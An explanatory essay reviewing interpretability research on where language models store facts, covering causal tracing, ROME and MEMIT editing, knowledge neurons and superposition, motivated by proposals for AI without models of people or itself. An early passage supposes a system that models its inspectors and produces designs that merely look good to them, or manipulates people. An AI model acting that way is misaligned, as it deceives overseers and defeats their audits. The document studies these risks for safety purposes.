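# Where language models keep facts, and where they keep reasoning about people and themselves

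## What does it mean to say that knowledge sits in one place in a network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Doing this well takes a lot of knowledge. For example, a model that continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has learned a fact about a building. If it also continues "Anna thinks the Space Needle is in Portland, so to see it she will take a train to" with "Portland", it has distinguished what Anna believes from the truth. Programmers didn't write in either ability. Both came from training, and both depend somehow on the billions of numbers set during training. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of such networks, and one of its older questions is whether the numbers behind a given piece of knowledge are close together or spread throughout the network.

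The question matters in practice for a proposal about AI safety. In early 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay urging more work on advanced AI that contains no models of how humans think or what they prefer or approve of. Their main reason is that people could audit such a system more reliably. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before they build anything. If the system has no model of people, it has no way to aim at the inspectors' approval, so a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If the system does model the inspectors, its design could look good to them without being good, so the inspection is weaker evidence. The essay compares this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead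 of the material.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They argue that a system with an accurate model of human psychology is only a small design change away from one that manipulates people, and that flipping the sign of an objective could do far more damage if the objective is tied to human preferences than if it is about puzzles. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts, though they call this added risk small. They do not present these arguments as decisive. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on what people want, and that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

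Their essay leaves out the system's knowledge of itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) addresses this by proposing a design called Scientist AI, which would only model the world and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no lasting goals and no situational awareness, meaning no knowledge of what it is or the circumstances it is running in.

Both proposals describe systems that would never acquire the unwanted knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, for instance, that training in an artificially generated virtual world is much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. Language models, by contrast, learned chemistry and human psychology from the same human writing. Anyone who wants an AI with technical expertise but no models of people or of itself must therefore either train it differently or remove those models after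 training. Whether removal is feasible seems to depend on how the network stores the knowledge.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts "The Space Needle is in the city of" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Take a fairly small model with 4,096 numbers per vector. The vector for "Needle" starts out as little more than a dictionary entry, and the model then passes it through a stack of layers, say 32, each of which adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

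x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. A researcher can therefore ask how much each part pushed the model towards "Seattle".

The attention part is made of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", and the vector there starts with no information about any tower. A head at that position compares the vector for "of" with the vectors of the earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mixture. One set of numbers in the head determines these weights, and another determines what information it copies.

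The MLP (Zhang and colleagues call it the feed-forward network) works on each token's vector by itself. It is made of neurons, and each neuron j has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its key, that is, it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ, and adds its value vector to the stream in proportion:

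MLP(x) = Σ s_j v_j, where s_j = σ(x · k_j)

This looks a lot like a memory. A key that matches "Space Needle" could go with a value that pushes towards "Seattle", so the MLP is the usual candidate for where facts are stored. Even one MLP is large, with 16,384 neurons and about 134 million numbers in the example model.

Those numbers are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. The neuron strengths s_j and the residual stream are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. In the first example, "Seattle" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the weights have to supply it. In the second, "Portland" is already in the prompt, and the weights supply a procedure for keeping track of who believes what. Looking for a fact may well require different methods from looking for a procedure.

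### Reading, disturbing, rewriting

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. A researcher could record the residual stream at the last token of each of several hundred landmark names and train a probe to predict the landmark's country. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in readable form. But Zhang and colleagues write that "Decodability is not causality", so the probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

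To find out what the model uses, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy chosen activations from one run into the other. If copying a vector from a run about the Space Needle into a run about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from "Paris" to "Seattle", then that vector carries something that determines the answer. In causal tracing, the best-known variant for facts, they scramble the landmark's name with noise and then restore clean activations piece by piece. In ablation, a cruder method, they set chosen units to zero, or to their average value, and measure what the model can no longer do. Each test needs its own run of the model, so an exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, and researchers often draw up a shortlist with faster approximations first.

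Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, rather than removing part of them, and leaves the weights unchanged. The vector is usually a multiple of the difference between the average activations over texts that show some behaviour and the average over texts that show the opposite. If that difference also captures other properties that distinguish the two sets of texts, adding the vector will change those too.

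Low-rank updates change a model's weights. The smallest kind, a rank-one update, adds the outer product of two vectors, u and w, to a weight matrix. The new matrix produces extra output along u whenever its input has a component along w, and its output for inputs perpendicular to w is unchanged. LoRA, a common training method, learns a few such pairs of vectors while keeping the original matrix fixed.

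### Three senses of "localized"

"The fact is localized" can now mean at least three things.

Representational localization means that the information can be read from a small set of units. A stricter definition also requires that it be easier to read from that set than from other sets of the same size, since it may be just as readable elsewhere.

Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the relevant behaviour without changing unrelated behaviour. For example, the model's answer about the Space Needle changes, but it still gives the correct location of the Eiffel Tower and writes grammatical English.

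Editable localization means that changing a small region of the weights changes the knowledge and little else. After the change, the model should give the new answer even when the question is reworded, and its answers about unrelated facts should stay the same. To claim that one region is special, a researcher also has to show that the same procedure works worse in other regions.

Evidence for one of these three claims need not support the others, as two small constructed cases show. Suppose two neurons carry identical copies of the information and the rest of the network uses only the first. A probe on the second neuron scores perfectly, but silencing that neuron changes nothing. Or suppose the answer depends on whether two neurons have the same sign, with each sign equally likely. Silencing either neuron ruins the answer, but a probe on only one of them does no better than chance.

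Knowing that an activation causally affects the output is not enough to know which weights to edit. Suppose patching shows that the residual stream at "Needle" after layer 20 is decisive. Twenty layers have already added to that vector, so the result does not identify which weights contributed the decisive part. Editing a different layer might work equally well, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added.

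Inferring a location from a successful edit is no safer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2024) constructed a case in which the evidence from editing looked strong, then found that the best possible edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit gives "little to no evidence" that the behaviour is encoded at that location. They edited internal representations, not the original weights, so the result does not directly measure editable localization. But with either kind of edit, it is a mistake to infer that something was stored at a location because a change there works.

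Each of these claims also needs a unit and a budget. The unit is whatever the researcher counts (layers, heads, neurons, directions or single weights), and the budget is how many of them the claim allows. In the example model, "the fact sits in one MLP out of 32" still covers 134 million weights. A rank-one update to that MLP's matrix of value vectors involves one layer, one matrix and one pair of directions. The update takes 20,480 numbers to write down but can alter all 67 million entries of the matrix. Whether this is a tiny change or an enormous one depends on the counting rule, so two studies with different rules can report "highly localized" and "widely distributed" about the same network without disagreeing.

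### Neurons and directions

The choice of unit matters most between neurons and directions, because a feature (some property the network represents, such as "this is about Seattle") can be spread over many neurons and still lie along a single direction. Suppose a network has four neurons and a feature lies along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). When the feature is fully present, each neuron has activation 0.5. The feature's strength is computed with a dot product, which gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If an experimenter silences one neuron, the result falls only to 0.75, and they might report that no single neuron matters much. If they instead subtract the component of the activations along the feature's direction, the result falls to 0.

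Silencing the neuron also distorts other features. Suppose a second feature lies along (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), perpendicular to the first. With the first neuron silenced, this feature's reading also drops to 75% when it is present. When only the first feature is present, the second now reads −0.25 instead of 0. Removing the first feature's direction leaves the second feature unchanged.

Four neurons have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap a little. The best arrangement of five directions in four dimensions gives every pair an overlap of −0.25. If one feature is present, it reads 1 and the other four read −0.25, and a function that sets negative values to zero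 removes those four readings. If two are present, each reads 0.75 and the rest are still negative. If all five are present, the vectors cancel and every feature reads 0. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

On this view, we should expect to find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names; training does not have to align features with individual neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, suggests treating such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders are small, separate networks meant to undo this compression. They re-describe an activation vector as a sum of a few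 directions from a learned list, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has entries.

Superposition also limits how cleanly a feature can be removed. With the five overlapping directions, deleting one reduces the readout of each of the others by about 6%. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rarer features are more likely to share space in this way, while frequent features may need directions with less overlap. It is less settled how far the small worked examples carry over to real language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* expects real models to show superposition and to have some neurons that respond to one feature and others that respond to several, but treats the exact geometry as much more uncertain.

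### The hypothesis

Work on facts has often started from the assumption that a fact can be traced to a few storage units, called "knowledge neurons". Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, call this the knowledge localization assumption and think it may be too rigid. Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, a small proof of concept, reaches a weaker, comparative conclusion that factual knowledge is more localized and associative knowledge depends on distributed representations. Associative knowledge is not the same as reasoning about people, but it is natural enough to extend the idea. The Space Needle's location looks like a single entry in a table, while working out what Anna will do takes a record of what she believes, a record of what is true, and some way of choosing between them.

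The hypothesis being tested has two parts. The first is that facts are more concentrated in language models than reasoning about people and about the model itself, when both are measured with the same definition of concentration, the same units and the same budget. The second is that the more concentrated a kind of knowledge is, the easier it is to remove without harming the rest. If both are true, that is a problem for anyone who wants a language model with technical expertise but no models of people, because the facts they want to keep would be easier to remove than the models of people.

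## How does a language model store and recall a single fact?

A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" has to supply the word from its weights. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed an account of how this happens, mostly by studying GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. In 2026, two groups repeated part of that work on newer models and found large differences between the models.

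### From the tower to the city

By the last token, "of", the model has to combine the subject (the Eiffel Tower) with the relation (the city it is in). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly. They found that recall happens in three steps.

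In the first step, the early MLPs enrich the vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject. To see what this vector contains, Geva and colleagues used the model's output step to convert it into a ranking of words partway through the layers. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In the upper-middle layers, the share came close to 50%. In the vectors that GPT-2 XL starts from, it averaged only 19.3%, even for the best token of each name. Zeroing the MLP outputs at this position in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

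In the second step, attention carries information about the relation to the last token, "of", and in the third it retrieves the answer from the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this order by stopping the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, in a window of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered it by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the other words peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

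In the third step, attention seems to fetch the answer itself. The attention output at the last token had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy the top word from that vector. Some of the knowledge is also in the attention heads' own weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the subject to that answer, and these links were spread over 150 heads.

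Even a simple fact like this one uses several early MLPs and some later attention heads. The percentages are less exact than they look, because turning a mid-layer vector into words is approximate, especially in the early layers. Blocking attention in a few layers also doesn't stop information that moved earlier. But the main contrast appears in both models, with MLPs adding information about the subject and attention picking out the answer.

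### The MLP as a memory

The idea that MLPs store facts is older than this account. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the MLP's formula, with its keys and values, is almost the same as that of a neural memory, an earlier kind of network component built to look up stored vectors. The one difference is that a neural memory rescales the match strengths to add up to 1. An MLP doesn't, so many of its neurons can be strongly active at once. The paper conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the matching value vector favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern.

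*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looked for the neurons behind particular facts. It gave the model fill-in-the-blank sentences and used an attribution method to score neurons by their effect on the correct answer. Suppressing the top-scoring neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. Other texts that expressed the same fact also tended to activate these neurons. The paper included two early attempts to update or erase facts through these neurons. The open questions it listed included how the neurons interact and whether a model can use the stored fact for anything beyond filling in a blank.

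Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula, but uses "key" to mean a neuron's activation instead of the pattern the neuron detects. This difference matters for the editing method below.

### Causal tracing

The knowledge-neuron method starts with single units. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly at which token and in which layer the model's activity decides the answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

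1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The model loses some of the information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but force the vector at one token and one layer back to its clean value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

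Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% in the restored run. The total effect of the noise is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. The indirect effect of the restored vector is 40 − 10 = 30 points. The researchers repeat the restored run for every token and layer to map the indirect effect across the model.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output. The new finding was the strong effect in the middle of the network at the subject's last token.

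Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which had put the information there. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They also repeated the restored run with the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then did almost nothing, while restoring one in a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. The vectors in the lowest layers apparently help only because the middle MLPs then process them.

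From this they proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention later copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Their proposal therefore placed facts in one type of component, at one token, and in a range of layers rather than a specific layer for each fact. A year later, Geva and colleagues' results extended the range down to the early MLPs and added the attention heads.

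### Rewriting one fact

If a middle MLP really works as a memory, it should be possible to write a new entry into it. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix in one layer:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

- W is the second matrix of the MLP, whose columns are the neurons' value vectors. W′ is the same matrix after the edit.
- k is the key for the subject. Here "key" means the full list of neuron activations in that MLP at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random lead-in texts. The MLP's output for the subject is Wk.
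- C describes the keys that ordinary text produces. Each entry is the average product of two neurons' activations, estimated from Wikipedia.
- Λ is the change in output, rescaled: Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).
- v is the output that the MLP should give for the subject after the edit. ROME finds it by searching for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer while changing little about how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".

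This formula gives the matrix that maps the key k exactly to v while changing the outputs for the other keys as little as possible.

A case with two neurons shows how it works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the MLP's output equals its key. Let the subject's key be k = (1, 0) and the target output be v = (0, 1). The old output is (1, 0), so the required change is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, which makes Λ = (−1, 1), and the edit is

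W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The subject's key now gives (0, 1), as intended. A key at right angles to it, (0, 1), still gives (0, 1), so the edit leaves that subject alone.

Suppose a second subject has the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the first. Its output was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is (0, 1.4) afterwards. This side effect occurs because the edit moves every key's output along (−1, 1) in proportion to that key's overlap with k, which is 0.6 here. If two landmarks have similar keys, editing the model to place one in Rome also shifts its output for the other towards Rome.

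The matrix C reduces the damage by steering the edit towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Suppose the subject's key is (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, a bystander with the key (1, 0) receives half of the change. If instead the first neuron's average squared activation is nine times the second's, that bystander receives only a tenth. The share received by a bystander with the key (0, 1) rises from half to nine tenths, but such keys should be rarer. How well C protects bystanders depends on the text used to estimate it.

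To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to learn, with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL this happened for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of the rewordings. On similar subjects, where the old answer was still right, the old answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary further training of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but it lowered the score on similar subjects to 40.4%. So a single ROME edit does leak to similar subjects, as the worked example predicts, but not by much. Editing with knowledge neurons barely worked in this test. The new answer had the higher probability in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the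 unedited model.

The edits also affected more than the answer word. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine, its generated text described him as collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister and inventing a vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field did not change. ROME works in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a prompt for a landmark in Seattle.

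ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and its results on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm the tracing results, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later showed that editing other layers can change a fact as well.

### Rewriting thousands

ROME's follow-up, MEMIT, came out the same year in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which reported that it could handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods. It first works out, for each fact, how the vector at the subject's last token would have to change for the model to give the new answer. It then divides that change among several MLPs. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it, the update in each layer covers all the facts at once:

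ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new facts' keys, and the columns of M are the outputs this layer should give for them. C again stands for the keys of ordinary text. MEMIT moves each output toward its target, whereas ROME forces an exact match. In the two-neuron example, MEMIT moves the output for k from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target. A larger C makes the step smaller and protects existing knowledge more. The steps from several layers add up in the residual stream, so no single matrix has to change drastically.

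*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives a time of about nine hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Mixing relations in one batch, such as birthplaces and employers, did not seem to make the results worse. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found that results for mixed batches were close to the average of the results for each relation edited separately.

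Applying edits one after another damages the model more. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, and answers about similar subjects got steadily worse with both. The decline was more gradual with MEMIT, but some of its edits failed.

Large batches of edits seriously harm current models too. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied MEMIT to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. The model got 89% of the new answers' tokens right after 1,000 simultaneous edits and 60% after 5,000. On reworded prompts, it got 52% and 25% right. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77% before editing to 64% after 1,000 edits and 1% after 5,000. The edits worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, but its mathematics score fell to zero after 3,000 edits.

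Kwon and colleagues attribute the collapse to the matrix C. Researchers usually estimate C from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so edits can disturb the directions that those abilities depend on. When Kwon and colleagues estimated C from text that the model itself had generated, Llama 3.1 scored 64.5% instead of 50.8% on the mathematics problems after 1,000 edits, and 11.3% instead of zero after 3,000. The improvement supports their explanation, but the low score after 3,000 edits shows that a better C only delays the collapse under MEMIT. The layers that researchers edit to change facts also affect mathematics and programming.

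### Tracing newer models

Kwon and colleagues first ran causal tracing on three model families to choose which layers to edit. They used 100 CounterFact prompts per model and kept those where the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by more than one percentage point. They traced each model's base version, which is trained only to continue text, and its instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions. The figures below are for the subject's last token. A share of 0.34 means restoring one layer's vector brought back 34% of the lost probability.

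| Model | Layers | Usable prompts out of 100 | Strongest layer | Share restored there | Share at the tenth-strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 32 | 52 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 32 | 51 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32 | 62 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 32 | 58 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 48 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
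| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 36 | 41 | 14 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

These are large differences for models of similar size. The strongest layer is about an eighth of the way through Llama 3.1 and more than a third of the way through OLMo 2. In Qwen3 it is layer 8 in the base version and layer 14 in the instruct version. Restoring one vector brings back most or all of the lost probability in Qwen3, but never much more than a third in the other two families.

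Kwon and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 has the sharpest concentration of facts. The table supports this only in the sense that a single vector is enough to recover the answer. The effect is not limited to a few layers, since restoring any one of layers 8 to 17 in the instruct version of Qwen3 brings back about 70% or more. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 has the narrowest profile, with shares of 0.32 to 0.34 at layers 3 to 5 and only 0.16 by layer 7.

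The heights also call for some caution. A share above 1 means that the restored run gave the right answer a higher probability than the clean run did, which can happen easily when the noise did little damage. If the probability falls from 3% to 1% and restoration raises it to 5%, the share is 2, and a few such prompts can raise the average when only 41 are usable. These shares also can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 XL figures. Dividing 8.7 by 18.6 gives about 0.47 for that model, but this is a ratio of two averages, while Kwon and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual prompts.

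Their experiment also restored whole residual-stream vectors without separating MLPs from attention, which is a real limitation for Qwen. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared the two components across architectures and confirmed that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-style models, but found factual associations more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. If that holds for Qwen3, MLP storage may explain less of its tall plateau than was assumed in choosing to edit its MLPs.

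Friedman and Song (2026) did separate the two in *Circuit-Diff*, using Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They repeated Meng and colleagues' freezing experiment and chose to edit layers 3 to 10, where freezing the MLPs mattered most relative to freezing attention. This agrees with the older account, but eight layers are nearly a third of the model. To map the MLPs' effects, they also restored ten MLP outputs at a time, as in the original method, which can't single out one layer.

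They then used MEMIT to change the model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and found that this single edit also altered a group of related associations. They identified the changes with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that represents the MLPs' computation as a sparse set of features. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, and at the end of the prompt. One feature at the subject promoted the word "Italy". Others, deeper in the network, responded to Caesar and Roman legions, to Romulus and Remus, and to rival popes. The features that disappeared were mostly at the prompt's last token in layers 15 to 25, and included one for the Louvre and one for the French Revolution.

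The transcoder was trained on the unedited model and described the edited one less well, so the list of features is probably incomplete. The features' locations also reflect the edit more than the original fact. MEMIT wrote to layers 3 to 10, so new features would be expected there wherever the model had stored "Paris". Some of the features that changed in those layers also changed in a dozen unrelated edits, and Friedman and Song suspect they are traces of the editing procedure.

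## Is a fact really kept in one place?

If a single middle-layer MLP holds the Eiffel Tower's location, tracing should lead to that MLP, editing it should work better than editing its neighbours, and the answer shouldn't depend on how someone words the question. Researchers have tested each of these predictions since 2023, and none has held up well for single layers. A weaker claim about a range of layers has held up better.

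### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects were strongest in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME worked best there too. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to overwrite the same fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured what share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better where that fact's tracing effect is stronger.

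At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the usual editing range, but edits inside the range still changed them.

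Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested MEMIT and two kinds of constrained further training, with other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was little help even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location would seem most useful.

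They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, tracing does show where the activations carry information, but not which weights to change.

Wang and Veitch tested the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where something is kept. They studied truthfulness rather than a stored fact, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head, chose the 16 heads whose probes best separated true from false answers, and added a steering vector at each one. The model's answers became more truthful. Steering 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

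The comparison was unfair, though. The steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe was likely to get a poor vector too. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using a form of LoRA that acts only on those heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, though none of them had high probe accuracy.

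It isn't known whether stored facts behave the same way, but ROME succeeds in editing facts at nearly every layer of GPT-J, which is at least a similar pattern.

### Neurons for grammar

The work on knowledge neurons made a bolder claim than tracing, because it linked a fact to a few individual units. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on a rule of grammar. "This" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search found one neuron with high scores for both "this" and "that", and another for the plural words. Suppressing neurons of this kind shifted the model's probabilities but had only a limited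 effect on which word it chose.

The small number of neurons is partly a product of the method. The search adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain, so it is designed to return a handful for any behaviour a researcher studies. This also applies to the original results on facts.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold patterns of word use that shouldn't be called "knowledge". This is partly a dispute about what the word means, and a fact could still be stored in a few neurons even if a grammar rule is too. Their result matters more for comparisons between kinds of knowledge. Number agreement applies to every countable noun, so it is nothing like a single entry in a table, but the search made it look as compact as a fact.

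### Rewording the question

Chen and colleagues proposed query localization as an alternative to the knowledge localization assumption. Under query localization, the neurons a search finds depend on the question as well as the fact. Causal tracing has a similar problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing, and demonstrates it by tracing two familiar facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings.

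| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect (of 48) |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |

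The layer found for the Eiffel Tower's location shifts by eight layers, a sixth of the network. Benz and colleagues tested only a few hand-picked prompts and say that firm conclusions would need a more thorough study. They also report that different wordings tended to lead to the same broad region, which fits the wide plateaus in Kwon and colleagues' tracing results. If ten neighbouring layers have nearly the same effect, a small change in the prompt can move the highest point by several layers without moving the plateau. So the table is good evidence against assigning a fact to one layer, but much weaker evidence against assigning it to a range of layers.

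A prompt's wording can also supply part of the answer. In the two Space Needle prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten top-ranked words by layer 2 or 3, long before the layer that tracing picked out. In the third prompt, which ends differently, it wasn't. Benz and colleagues suspect that the model links "downtown" directly to "Seattle". If so, some of what raises "Seattle" in the ranking has nothing to do with the landmark.

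### The layers that one fact needs

Restoring one layer at a time shows which layers can bring an answer back, but it doesn't show which ones the model needs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) designed a search for a minimal path, a set of layers that can produce the answer but no longer does if any layer is dropped. In their example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

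1. They find where the path ends. They take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all later layers, so that no later layer can develop them further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point, here layer 9.
2. They run the model on a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English", and save the activations at the name.
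3. They look for the longest first jump. They feed Merkel's starting vectors straight into a later layer and give the skipped layers the activations for Bill Gates. A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so it skips something necessary. Layer 4 is the highest layer that still gives "German", so it becomes the first layer of the path.
4. They take layer 4's output and look for the longest jump from there, which reaches layer 8.
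5. They continue in this way until the output of the last layer on the path, copied into all later layers, is enough for "German".

They look for a backup path by repeating the search without the end point from step 1, which lets the jumps go as far as the top of the network.

They ran this on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The main paths ended early, at layer 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. These averages agree well with the strongest layers in Kwon and colleagues' tracing of Llama 3.1 and the base version of Qwen3. Nearly all paths needed more than one layer, and the average was about five in Llama and seven in Qwen.

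In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. The skips were short, averaging 2.0 layers in Qwen and 0.7 in Llama. "Non-contiguous" fairly describes Qwen's paths, but two thirds of Llama's are an unbroken run of layers from the bottom of the network.

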